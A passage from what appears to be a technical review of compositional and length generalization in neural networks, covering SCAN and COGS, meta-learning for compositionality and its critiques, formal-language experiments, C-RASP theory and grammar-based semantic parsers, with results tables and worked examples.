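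In the SCAN variants of Moisio and colleagues, accuracy instead rose with compound divergence, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.96 at the three levels. Adding "swim" to the training set creates combinations such as "swim twice" that the "jump" test doesn't contain, so the training and test sets become less alike even as the test becomes easier. On CFQ, greater divergence mostly means that the test requires more combinations missing from training. Divergence rises in both cases, so it can't serve as a general measure of difficulty, though it may still work well for CFQ.

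A measure of the training data alone avoids this problem. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, used a version of SCAN with eight verbs, in which every input joins two commands. For inputs with "and", one verb never appeared in the first command during training but always did in testing. They varied how evenly the verbs were distributed in the second command, and measured this with the entropy

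H = −Σᵥ p(v) log₂ p(v),

where p(v) is the share of second commands that use the verb v. If they all use the restricted verb, H is 0. If half use it and the other seven verbs share the rest equally, H is about 2.4. If all eight are equally common, H reaches its maximum of 3.

Accuracy rose with entropy for Transformers, recurrent networks and convolutional networks, and the number of distinct training examples did not explain the rise. None of these networks had built-in knowledge of verb classes. Wold and colleagues also tested an equivariant network from Gordon and colleagues, which could solve the task even at low entropy. Varied data and a built-in symmetry can therefore substitute for each other on this task, at least for words in familiar patterns.

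Training on more of the word pairs that appear in the test may do little by itself. Henry (2026), in *Diversity Drives, Coverage Follows*, trained a small T5 on COGS and at first found a 26-point advantage for training sets that covered more of these pairs. But those sets also had about 4,000 distinct examples, while the others had 200. When both had 200 and were equally typical of the data, the advantage fell to 0.4 points. The benefit of more distinct examples is consistent with the control of Moisio and colleagues. Going from 200 examples to 4,000 adds words and structures that the smaller set lacks, whereas their control enlarged a set that already had more than 24,000 examples and kept its structures the same.

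### Can a larger network make up for narrow data?

On COGS, larger networks have not made up for structures missing from the training data. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) cites a 2024 result by Petty and colleagues that Transformers with up to 32 layers stayed near 0% on the structural categories. It also uses RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what a Transformer can compute, to argue that Transformers are capable of the ReCOGS task. If so, the failure comes from what the networks learn from the data, not from what they can represent. On SCAN, Patel and colleagues found that larger networks were more likely to overfit, and that adding verbs to the training data reduced the problem.

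In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug found that standard networks learned to handle new combinations of familiar tasks as both the data and the networks grew. This held only if the training tasks covered the space of possible tasks well enough.

### Limits that variety does not remove

Some learners can't generalize a rule however many examples they receive. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, proved this for kernel models, which apply a fixed transformation to the input and learn only how to weight the results. They assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For an input with two components, the model's output must then have this form:

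```
pair seen in training    f₁(first) + f₂(second) + f₁₂(first, second)
new pair                 f₁(first) + f₂(second)
```

The term f₁₂ lets the model fit any training set, because it can store a separate value for each pair. A new pair has no stored value, so the model can only add up what it learned about the two components. That is enough for adding numbers, but not for judging whether two items belong to the same group. Suppose that A and C are in one group and D and F are in another, that a positive output means "same group", and that all four of these pairs are new:

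```
same group         f₁(A) + f₂(C) > 0      f₁(D) + f₂(F) > 0
different groups   f₁(A) + f₂(F) < 0      f₁(D) + f₂(C) < 0
```

The two sums in the first line add up to f₁(A) + f₁(D) + f₂(C) + f₂(F), and so do the two in the second line. The same total would have to be both positive and negative, so no such model can get all four pairs right.

Because of its training data, a kernel model can fail even on tasks it can solve in principle. It may store part of each answer in f₁₂, which is then missing for new pairs, or it may rely on a coincidence in the training data that doesn't hold in the test. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that their theory also described several kinds of image-processing network, including Transformers, on tasks that are solvable in this sense. The impossibility proof applies less directly to networks that change their internal representations a lot during training. In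 Patel and colleagues' experiments, the vector for "jump" moved towards those of the other verbs, which can't happen in a kernel model with a fixed transformation.

Chang and colleagues describe a different limit in *The coverage principle* (2025). A model that works mainly by matching patterns can reliably generalize only by exchanging fragments that the training data show to be equivalent. For example, training might show that (2 + 3) × 2 and (1 + 4) × 2 both equal 10, and that (2 + 3) × 7 equals 35. The model could then replace 2 + 3 with 1 + 4 in the last expression and infer that (1 + 4) × 7 also equals 35. Without examples that connect the two fragments, it would have no basis for the exchange. This principle is close to GECA's swapping rule, but they present it as a limit on what a network can learn.

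Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found that Transformers can fail to generalize even when their training data is broad. They gave small Transformers six random substitution tables, each of which replaces every letter with another, and trained them to apply several tables in a row. The training data included 80% of all possible sequences of tables of a given length, which is more than 1,000 sequences at length four. Networks trained only on final answers still scored 0% on the remaining sequences, at every length from two to six.

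Such networks did much better with functions like "sort the letters" and "return the most frequent letter", but mainly because different sequences of these functions often do the same thing. Sorting the letters first, for instance, doesn't change which is most frequent. When Pruthi and colleagues split the data so that no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence, accuracy was 4%, compared with 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training.

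Networks that also learned to write out the result of each step were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length, including sequences of random tables. They were less accurate when functions appeared in different positions in testing than in training. The improvement again came from changing the training data, this time by adding intermediate steps rather than more varied final answers. Intermediate steps may matter less for SCAN and COGS, because their outputs already show what each part of the input contributes. For example, JUMP JUMP shows both the action and the repetition, whereas the last letter in a chain of substitutions gives no information about the letters in between.

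## Whether practice on many grammars teaches rules

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network on 100,000 small languages, each with its own hidden grammar that the network had to work out from a few examples. They call this meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). Adding verbs and phrase structures to a training set also makes it more varied, but the network still learns a single language in which every word keeps its meaning.

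### One episode

Each practice problem, or episode, has 14 examples that translate made-up words into colored circles, and about ten queries. Here is a shortened episode with the same grammar that Lake and Baroni later gave to people:

```
examples   dax → RED    wif → GREEN    lug → BLUE    zup → YELLOW
           dax fep                    →  RED RED RED
           wif blicket dax            →  GREEN RED GREEN
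           dax kiki lug               →  BLUE RED
           wif blicket dax kiki lug   →  BLUE GREEN RED GREEN

query      zup fep kiki lug           →  ?
```

"Fep" repeats the color before it three times, "blicket" puts the first color on both sides of the second, and "kiki" reverses the order of what is on either side of it. The last example shows that "kiki" applies after the other two. The answer to the query is therefore BLUE YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW. Like "jump" in SCAN, "zup" appears only on its own in the examples.

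The network is a standard Transformer with 1.4 million parameters. It takes the query and all the examples as one string and outputs an answer. Its weights change during practice but stay fixed in testing, so any information specific to a new language has to come from that string. Storing word meanings in the weights doesn't help, because "dax" can mean RED in one episode and be a function word in the next. A general way of working out meanings from examples would be useful in every episode.

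A program generates the hidden grammars from a template, each with four color words and three function words. A function takes one or two arguments and outputs them in some order, with repetitions. MLC therefore uses explicit grammars to make its training data, as SIP uses transducers, but its network has no symbolic component at test time.

### People and benchmarks

Twenty-five people studied the examples in stages and answered ten queries. Their answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the correct answer was longer than any in the examples. The best of ten MLC networks got every query right when it gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers according to their probabilities, it scored 82.4% overall and 77.8% on the queries with longer correct answers.

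The sampled scores are close to the human ones partly by design. During practice, Lake and Baroni replaced 20% of the correct answers with typical human errors, such as translating every word into one color, and they chose that share to match people's accuracy. The network then predicted people's answers about as well as a symbolic model with the grammar and the same error tendencies built in. It clearly beat the symbolic model on a second task, in which people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without seeing any examples, but it had trained on other people's guesses for that task.

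SCAN and COGS have only one grammar each, so Lake and Baroni made episodes for them by shuffling the vocabulary. For example, "jump" might mean WALK in one SCAN episode and LTURN in another. The table compares MLC with the same kind of Transformer after ordinary training.

| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, jump | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, around-right | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, opposite-right | 0% | 99.9% |
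| COGS, lexical categories | 93.9% | 99.1% |

Shuffling the words teaches the network that they are interchangeable, a property that equivariant networks have built into their architecture. For COGS, Lake and Baroni also had to supply lists of words to shuffle, including 406 common nouns. As with earlier word-swapping methods, the gains did not extend to longer sequences or new structures. MLC scored 0% on SCAN's length split and on the three structural categories of COGS.

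Lake and Baroni say that they "successfully address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge" by showing that networks can be as systematic as people when training optimizes them for it. They limit this claim to new episodes that resemble, as a whole, the ones the network practiced on, though the queries in an episode can go beyond its examples.

### Distilling a preference for simple languages

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), McCoy and Griffiths used meta-learning to give a network the inductive bias of a Bayesian learner, which assigns each hypothesis a prior probability and revises it as data come in. The hypotheses were formal languages built from a few operations, such as "one or more copies of", which turns AB into the language AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The prior favors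 languages with short definitions.

They transferred this preference to an LSTM by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a language from the prior and sample some strings from it.
2. Copy the LSTM and train the copy on some of the strings.
3. Test the copy on the others.
4. Adjust the original LSTM's weights so that the next copy would learn this language better.

This gives the LSTM starting weights from which it can learn simple languages quickly. Unlike MLC's Transformer, the LSTM still updates its weights when learning a new language.

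McCoy and Griffiths tested their LSTM on 56 languages kept out of this process. It learned from few examples almost as well as the Bayesian learner, while an LSTM with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner to do equally well. Their LSTM took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took up to seven days. This speed made it practical to train their LSTM on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, and it then handled recursion in English better than an ordinary LSTM.

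*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) denies that the network acquired a prior. A prior penalizes complicated hypotheses throughout learning, while starting weights only determine where learning begins. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each language after 6 to 15 passes through small sets of examples. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network fitted its training strings increasingly well but became worse at predicting new ones.

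They also object that the original score considered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. After training on 1,000 strings of aⁿbⁿ with n no higher than 16, the network had a perfect score, but it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to n = 38 and failed at every higher value they tried. Training on 100,000 strings raised this limit only to 45, whereas the Bayesian learner had found the rule itself, which works for every n. The network still generalized substantially beyond its training strings, but it did not learn to count exactly.

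### Three levels of evidence

Critics of MLC have mostly asked what we can conclude from its high scores. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, distinguish three levels of evidence. Benchmark evidence is accuracy on test data generated in the same way as the training data. Behavioral evidence comes from changing one feature at a time, such as query length, and checking whether the learner still applies the rule. Grammar-level evidence, the strongest, requires recovering an explicit grammar from the network's internal computations and showing that this grammar accounts for its answers.

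Tests at the first two levels can show that a network fails to apply a rule, but they can't show that it has one, because a network that had memorized enough patterns could give the same answers. Willkomm and colleagues tested MLC at these two levels and did not try to recover a grammar.

Their replicated Transformer scored 95.2% on the benchmark's 2,000 queries, which came from 200 test episodes. No test grammar exactly matched a practice grammar, but a grammar counted as new even if only its word assignments differed. When Willkomm and colleagues ignored the choice of words, 178 of the 200 grammars had a combination of three function rules that also occurred in practice. Another 21 combined familiar rules in a new way, and only one contained an unfamiliar rule. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether the network can attach new words to familiar rules. The human task is a better test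 in this respect, because Lake and Baroni excluded its grammar from practice under every assignment of words and colors.

The overall score also doesn't show that the networks did very poorly in some episodes. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025), an earlier critique from much of the same group, reports an episode with words for "twice" and "thrice" in which one of Lake and Baroni's own networks got only 41% of its sampled answers right. The network often did things three times when the word meant "twice". The only example of "twice" in that episode also contained "thrice", so there was little evidence to learn from, but a learner that kept track of both words would at least have given them different meanings.

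### Failures within the practiced range

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, wrote 100 new queries for the grammar of the human task. They used a released network that had practiced with correct answers only, and tried each query with every assignment of words to colors. The network got 51 of the queries right under every assignment, 24 under some and 25 under none. Two of the queries they discuss differ by a single word:

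```
zup blicket zup kiki zup fep   →  YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW
dax blicket zup kiki zup fep   →  YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED
```

The first query was part of Lake and Baroni's test, and the network could answer it. It got the second right under only 46% of the assignments, or 64% when Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the order of the examples. The difference between the queries may arise because the first answer contains only one color, so the network can't put the colors in the wrong order. The effect of color choice is harder to explain. With the examples in their original order, accuracy on the second query was 62% when "zup" meant green but 16% when it meant yellow. A network that had learned rules for arbitrary words would do equally well with either.

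Willkomm and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as queries grew longer, from 98.4% at two words to 64.5% at eight, although practice had included queries of up to eight words and no answer was longer than the longest in practice. With the grammar and examples held fixed, accuracy still fell from 92.7% at three words to 67.1% at eight.

Only 8% of practice queries had six or more words, so lack of exposure may partly explain the network's difficulty with long queries. It can't be the whole explanation, because the network scored above 93% on short queries that used a rule with a long output, even though some of those rules were much rarer than long queries. Long queries usually apply several rules or apply a rule to longer phrases, and the network had difficulty with both.

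The clearest example combines a function that reverses the order of its arguments, which I call "swap", with one that keeps the order, which I call "join". I replace the other made-up words with color names. The percentages show how often the replicated Transformer was right on 5,000 sets of queries of this form.

```
first part    red swap blue join green                →  BLUE GREEN RED           100%
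second part   blue green red swap yellow              →  YELLOW BLUE GREEN RED    98.8%
whole         red swap blue join green swap yellow    →  YELLOW BLUE GREEN RED    0%
```

The second part starts from the correct answer to the first, so a learner that can do both parts has what it needs to answer the whole. The network answered both parts correctly in 98.8% of the sets but never answered the whole correctly. About 80% of the time it wrote YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED, as if "join" were another "swap". It was always right when all three functions were "swap", so it could handle three functions in one query.

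The whole query also requires the learner to infer from the examples how the words group together. Willkomm and colleagues checked that the examples are enough to determine the grouping, given the template behind the grammars. The network that had practiced with only correct answers also scored 0% on the whole query, but 90% of its answers matched the result of some other grouping. This suggests a narrower problem, in which the network has learned what "swap" and "join" do but groups the words wrongly in a longer query. That doesn't explain the replicated network's usual answer, because no grouping lets "join" reverse blue and green.

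### Rules of an unfamiliar form

Willkomm and colleagues also gave the replicated Transformer new kinds of rule and showed it examples of each. These are its scores on new queries with single words as arguments:

| Rule shown in the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| familiar form, one argument | 94% |
| familiar form, two arguments | 95% |
| new pairing of a familiar input form and a familiar output pattern | 95% |
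| function word before its one argument | 45% |
| function word before its two arguments | 13% |
| three arguments | 34% |
| two arguments, of which the output omits the second | 31% |

The third row is a real success because the network had never practiced those pairings. Each rule in the later rows departs from the template in one respect, and accuracy drops sharply even though the examples show the rule just as often. When the function word came before two arguments, the network could reproduce only 69% of the examples it was given, so it was already failing before it had to generalize. For the last two rows, it reproduced essentially all the examples but still got about two thirds of the new queries wrong.

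The network also treated each color word as standing for exactly one color. In some episodes, the examples implied that "dax" meant BLUE YELLOW but never showed the word alone. Given "dax" by itself, the network always output a single color, even in the 328 episodes where it reproduced every example correctly.

The network's ability to learn repetition also depended on what it had practiced. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that it could learn a word for repeating something two to eight times, the range it had practiced, but not one or nine times. After they retrained it without any rules whose output had four items, it could no longer reliably learn to repeat something four times, even though it had practiced three and five.

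Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network substitutes new words into structures it has practiced and does not work out the rules from the examples. Their results fit this well if "structures" includes new pairings of familiar halves.

### How much of the original claim survives?

Lake and Baroni had already said that MLC would not handle kinds of generalization it had not practiced, so they could have predicted its failures with the misplaced function words, the third argument and the ninth repetition. That limit doesn't explain the decline on queries of familiar length, the effect of changing a color, or the query with "swap" and "join", whose rules and length were within the practiced range. Those results count against the claim even when it is restricted to kinds of generalization MLC had practiced.

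The claim was also about matching people, but nobody has given people the new tests. People made errors on almost a fifth of the original queries, and they might well do worse on eight words than on two. Willkomm and colleagues accept that their results don't refute MLC as a model of human learning. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans* provides some independent support for the comparison. Its meta-learned networks generalized to new combinations of colors and animals and, like people, learned better from examples grouped in blocks than from mixed ones. But people who had learned words for "three times" and "five times" could probably learn one for "four times", as Goodale and Mascarenhas expect.

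Goodale and Mascarenhas add that matching human behavior would not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, which was to explain why minds are systematic. MLC offers at least a partial explanation, since practice rewards systematic answers. But practice does not guarantee such answers, and this matters because MLC fails even within the range it practiced.

Wider practice might remove many of the failures. A template with function words in more positions would presumably fix the errors on those rules, and Lake and Baroni suggest adding MLC episodes to the ordinary training of large language models. Willkomm and colleagues doubt this would be enough for combinations like "swap" and "join", because the network had already practiced both rules, and practicing the combination would only add one more familiar structure. They cite an experiment with visual puzzles in which removing two-step combinations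 from practice cut accuracy on three-step ones from 87% to 21%.

How often each kind of rule appears during training also matters. When Goodale and Mascarenhas made all output lengths from two to eight equally common, the retrained network had trouble generalizing at all. Nobody has yet retrained MLC on a much broader family of grammars to see whether the failure on "swap" and "join" disappears or just moves to longer combinations.

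## Inputs longer or deeper than those in training

Automata and stacks have their clearest advantage on inputs longer or deeper than the training examples. MLC failed on SCAN's length split, while NeSS solved it with a stack. AM-Parser handled the deepest nesting in SLOG.

Generalizing to longer inputs differs from generalizing to new combinations of words because every training set has a longest example. Adding verbs to SCAN gives a network more evidence about verbs in general. But if no training string has more than 40 symbols, a rule that works at any length and a rule that stops working after 40 symbols fit the training data equally well, and adding longer strings only raises the limit. An automaton avoids this problem because it uses the same transitions at step 400 as at step 4.

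### Two ways to compute parity

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. It is the simplest case of state tracking, which means keeping a record up to date as changes arrive one at a time. An automaton needs only two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them at every 1. A network could instead count all the 1s at once and look up whether that number is even:

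```
input                        1     0     1     1     0     1
automaton          even  →   odd   odd   even  odd   odd   even
count and look up            four 1s  →  even
```

Both methods can be right on every string up to the training length. If that length is 40, the network has learned which numbers from 0 to 40 are even, but training has given it no information about 41.

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied methods like the second one. They call a method a shortcut if it needs far fewer layers than the string has symbols. They proved that Transformers can use shortcuts to simulate any finite automaton on strings of a given length. One such shortcut works out how each pair of neighboring symbols changes the state, then how each group of four does, and so on. This takes six rounds for 64 symbols and seven for 65. Many automata, including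 the one for parity, also have shortcuts that need the same number of layers at any length.

Transformers trained in the ordinary way learned shortcuts for simulating a wide variety of automata. These shortcuts worked at the trained lengths but generalized poorly to other lengths. The Transformers could represent an automaton's behavior at a given length without learning a method that worked on longer strings.

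### Adding a stack or a tape

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested how much built-in memory helps. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts formal languages by the kind of machine they require. Regular languages need only a finite automaton, context-free languages also need a stack, and context-sensitive languages need a tape the machine can read and write anywhere. The researchers trained networks on 15 tasks across these three levels, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500.

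The scores below are the percentage of output symbols that were correct in the best run, which is more lenient than exact-match accuracy. Guessing would score 20% on modular arithmetic and sorting, and 50% on the other tasks.

| Task | Level | Plain recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | Recurrent with stack | Recurrent with tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| parity | regular | 100 | 100 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
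| reversing a string | context-free | 62 | 61 | 62 | 100 | 100 |
| modular arithmetic with brackets | context-free | 41 | 59 | 33 | 96 | 95 |
| writing a string twice | context-sensitive | 50 | 58 | 53 | 53 | 100 |
| binary addition | context-sensitive | 50 | 56 | 54 | 53 | 100 |
| binary multiplication | context-sensitive | 50 | 53 | 52 | 53 | 59 |
| sorting symbols | context-sensitive | 28 | 99 | 92 | 78 | 71 |

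The recurrent networks followed the hierarchy fairly closely. In modular arithmetic, the network with a stack used it as a programmer would, storing the current result when a bracket opened and retrieving it when the bracket closed. The network had no explicit grammar or instructions for when to use the stack, but the stack itself is a built-in symbolic structure.

Reversing a string mainly requires memory. A stack alone didn't help much with SCAN's length split, which also requires a network to learn what each word does. Even a tape didn't help much with multiplication, which takes more computation than these networks could do in one pass.

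These results come from small, older networks. Delétang and colleagues also point out that a failure shows only that their training didn't find weights that work, not that no such weights exist. A shortage of data doesn't explain the failures, since they generated new strings throughout training.

Recurrence doesn't guarantee generalization to longer inputs either. In *Learning Transductions and Alignments with RNN Seq2seq Models*, Wang (2023) trained recurrent networks to copy, reverse and repeat strings of 6 to 15 letters. The networks learned these tasks at the trained lengths but didn't learn the general functions, even with attention.

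### Which tasks can a Transformer extend?

Transformers don't follow the hierarchy, since they failed on parity but could do sorting, which is at a higher level. Sorting symbols only requires counting how many of each kind there are. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) explains such differences using C-RASP, a small programming language built around counting. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet a condition, add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". It can use positions only in limited ways, such as looking at the previous symbol or at every second one.

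Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a C-RASP program for brackets nested up to four levels deep. In words, it checks two things:

```
at every position    opening brackets so far − closing brackets so far is from 0 to 4
at the end           opening brackets = closing brackets
```

These conditions work equally well for ten brackets and ten thousand, but only when there is one kind of bracket. With two kinds, the counts are correct for "( [ ) ]" even though the brackets cross.

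Huang and colleagues proved that if a task has a C-RASP program, an idealized learner will eventually generalize to longer inputs. This learner is given the right answer for every string up to length n/2 and chooses the simplest Transformer that fits them all (for example, one with few layers and small weights). Once n is large enough, that Transformer is also right on every string up to length n, because the learner can choose from only finitely many sufficiently simple algorithms, and every wrong one eventually makes a mistake on a training string.

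C-RASP has no program for parity, for copying arbitrary strings, or for adding numbers of arbitrary length. It can compare two counts, but it can't test whether an arbitrarily large count is even. Copying requires too much information to pass from the first half of the string to the second. A count up to N takes only about log N bits, while an arbitrary string of N symbols takes a number of bits proportional to N.

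A Transformer may still be able to do such a task at any given length. But according to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), it would need more parameters or larger weights as the length grows, and training tends to favor simpler solutions.

The theory predicted the experimental results well. Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 of 17 regular languages and proved that the other four have none. After training on strings of up to 50 symbols, Transformers generalized to lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 languages but not on the other four. One of those four only requires checking that the last symbol other than "e" is "b", which a two-state automaton can do easily.

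*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, August 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. This matters because transformers' performance at new lengths can differ greatly between very similar languages, as it did between strings made of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" and strings made of "ab" and "aabb".

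### How long do the training strings have to be?

Huang and colleagues' theorem doesn't give a sufficient training length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no algorithm can calculate one from the size of the C-RASP program, even for programs with only two levels of counting. For Transformers that calculate with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, an algorithm can calculate a sufficient length, but in the worst case that length grows exponentially with the size of the program.

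Parity has a C-RASP program if no string can contain more than k 1s, yet Transformers still fail to generalize when k is 50. One possible reason is that this task needs many training examples. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a number of examples exponential in k is enough to learn it, and that far fewer are enough to learn to check whether a string has more than k 1s. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that limited parity needs so many examples, but Transformers did generalize much better on the second task.

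Longer training strings can be worth far more than additional short ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, consider N random strings of up to K symbols from an alphabet of s letters. For Transformers with fixed precision, they prove that, with high probability, the error rate on longer strings is at most

ρB / (N · a(K)),  where a(K) = Pr(Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C).

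Here B depends mainly on the network sizes, ρ is s/(s − 1), and C is a length threshold for the task. The quantity a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K tries, each with success probability 1/s. It reflects how likely a random string is to reveal the differences that matter at greater lengths.

Suppose s is 2 and C is 15. Raising K from 15 to 30 increases a(K) from 1/32,768 to about 0.57, so the same guarantee requires about 1/19,000 as many strings. If K is below 15, a(K) is zero and the formula gives no guarantee for any number of strings. In an experiment with a fixed total number of training symbols, a few long strings could likewise work better than many short ones.

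### How much data does state tracking take?

Perhaps a developer could avoid the problem by training on every length that will occur in use. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much data this would take. Their main task was to add a list of numbers modulo m, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by m. With m = 2, this is parity. They trained networks in three ways, shown here for m = 5:

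```
final answer only             2 1 0 3 4   →   0
totals after the input        2 1 0 3 4   →   2 3 3 1 0
totals alongside the input    2→2   1→3   0→3   3→1   4→0
```

They compared a six-layer Transformer with an LSTM and a dense state-space model, another kind of recurrent network. The dense model updates its state by

hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁,

where each input symbol x has its own matrix A(x). An automaton's transitions can take exactly this form, but here the network has to learn the matrices from data.

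Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. The whole study took more than 200,000 training runs. These are the numbers of examples needed for parity, with strings of up to 20 symbols in both training and testing:

| Training format | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| final answer only | not learned | 64 | 38 |
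| totals after the input | 744 | 13,400 | not learned |
| totals alongside the input | about 2,000 | 2 | 2 |

The recurrent networks did best when the totals appeared alongside the input, because each total then specified what their state should be at that step. They had trouble writing all the totals after the input, which requires remembering all of it. The Transformer did best in that format, probably because it could look back at the totals it had already written. With m = 5 and each model in its best format, the Transformer needed about 1,700 examples and the LSTM needed 80.

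Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether learning one length helps with another. They calculated a sharing factor

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint,

where Nₙ is the number of examples needed by a network that handles only length n, and N_joint is the number needed by one network that handles all lengths from 2 to L. If κ is above 1, learning carries over between lengths. For addition modulo 5, κ was well above 1 for both recurrent networks, except when they wrote the totals afterwards. For the Transformer it was only 0.28 in that format, so one Transformer for all lengths needed more than three times as many examples as separate ones needed in total.

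At twice the trained length, the Transformer did no better than chance in any format. Untrained position vectors may be part of the reason, but they can't explain the low sharing factor, because that factor concerns only trained lengths. The networks were small and not pretrained, so a large language model could need a very different number of examples.

### Positions and loops

Untrained positions are the easiest part of the problem to fix. Huang and colleagues started each training string at a random point in a longer range of positions, so the network trained on all of them. But this doesn't make parity or arbitrary copying learnable. Delétang and colleagues tried four ways of encoding positions, plus no encoding, and none solved parity. An encoding suited to the task can still help a lot, as relative positions did for addition in Ontañón and colleagues' experiments.

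Looping a network's layers lets it vary the number of steps it takes. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) applied the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for inputs that needed them. In the pairing method for parity, such a network could run a seventh round for 65 symbols. Their networks generalized well to longer inputs on several tasks. But they chose tasks with a known step-by-step solution, in which a Transformer can already extend each step to new lengths. The approach therefore still requires some knowledge of how to solve the task, though less than supplying an automaton does.

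### Writing out the steps

A Transformer can also write intermediate results and read them back, which gives it more steps of computation. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, show that this helps with length only if the steps have a suitable format. In the running-total format, writing the fifteenth total requires finding the fifteenth input, and Transformers have trouble extending that kind of search to new lengths. Their format for parity needs only counting:

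```
input                  1 1 0 1                three 1s
written steps          even odd even odd      stop after four words, one more than the 1s
answer                 odd
```

In one output format for parity, the network repeatedly writes the opposite of the previous word and stops when it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. C-RASP can express both operations. Transformers trained with this format on lengths of up to 30 did well at lengths of up to 60, while those trained with an ordinary format failed.

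Kraus and colleagues proved that if the set of symbols is fixed, written steps within C-RASP can't solve problems outside a class called TC⁰. Researchers believe that tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is one such problem. Kraus and colleagues therefore gave each position a unique marker, called a signpost, and allowed more signposts for longer inputs. In theory, Transformers can then learn to carry out any computation at new lengths, if the steps also record each change of value. In practice, signposts extended the five-object task to about 1.7 times the trained length, and recording changes improved the results further.

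### Are written steps a form of scaffolding?

These experiments use explicit grammars and automata to produce training data. A program carried out the correct procedure and recorded the steps, so for parity and modular addition the network learned from a record of an automaton's states. Wei's system with learned combinations was similarly trained on the results of parses by fixed rules. At test time, the network has no automaton and must determine each step itself, using its own output as memory. The signpost format makes that memory resemble a machine's tape with numbered cells, but the network still has to learn what to write in them.

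The case would be different if a network trained only on final answers discovered useful steps by itself, but neither Kraus and colleagues nor Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this.

Recurrent networks can solve simple tasks without written steps. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained the dense state-space model on parity problems of mixed lengths, using only the final answers, it was perfect at twice the trained length in all four of their tests. The LSTM was perfect in three and at chance in the fourth. State tracking therefore doesn't always require an explicit automaton, and a network that updates its state one symbol at a time can learn the transitions from examples. Delétang and colleagues found no comparable success in networks without added memory on tasks that require a stack, such as reversing a string.

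## Natural language and large pretrained models

SCAN, COGS and SLOG follow fixed rules, and each input has one correct output. People typing questions into a real system can phrase the same request in many ways. An explicit grammar has to cover all these phrasings, while a network pretrained on a lot of text may already handle many of them.

### What a grammar costs on real questions

Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, combined a grammar with pretrained networks to try to get the benefits of both. Their grammar component, NQG, searches for the smallest synchronous grammar that still explains the training examples, as Qiu and colleagues' later program does. A network based on BERT then chooses among the grammar's possible derivations of a new question. The combined system, NQG-T5, returns the answer of a fine-tuned T5 when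 the grammar has no derivation.

They tested it on SCAN, GeoQuery and Spider. Spider is a collection of questions that people wrote about many different databases, with answers in SQL. In the table, coverage is the percentage of test questions for which the grammar gives any answer. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

| Test | Grammar coverage | Grammar alone | T5 alone | NQG-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
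| SCAN, longer outputs | 100 | 100 | 14.4 | 100 |
| SCAN, very different combinations | 100 | 100 | 15.4 | 100 |
| GeoQuery, standard split | 80.2 | 76.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| GeoQuery, new query patterns | 64.5 | 61.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 43.3 | 37.4 | 39.1 | 52.2 |
| GeoQuery, very different combinations | 43.7 | 41.1 | 54.3 | 56.6 |
| Spider, random split | 1.5 | 1.3 | 82.0 | 81.8 |
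| Spider, very different combinations | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60.9 | 60.8 |

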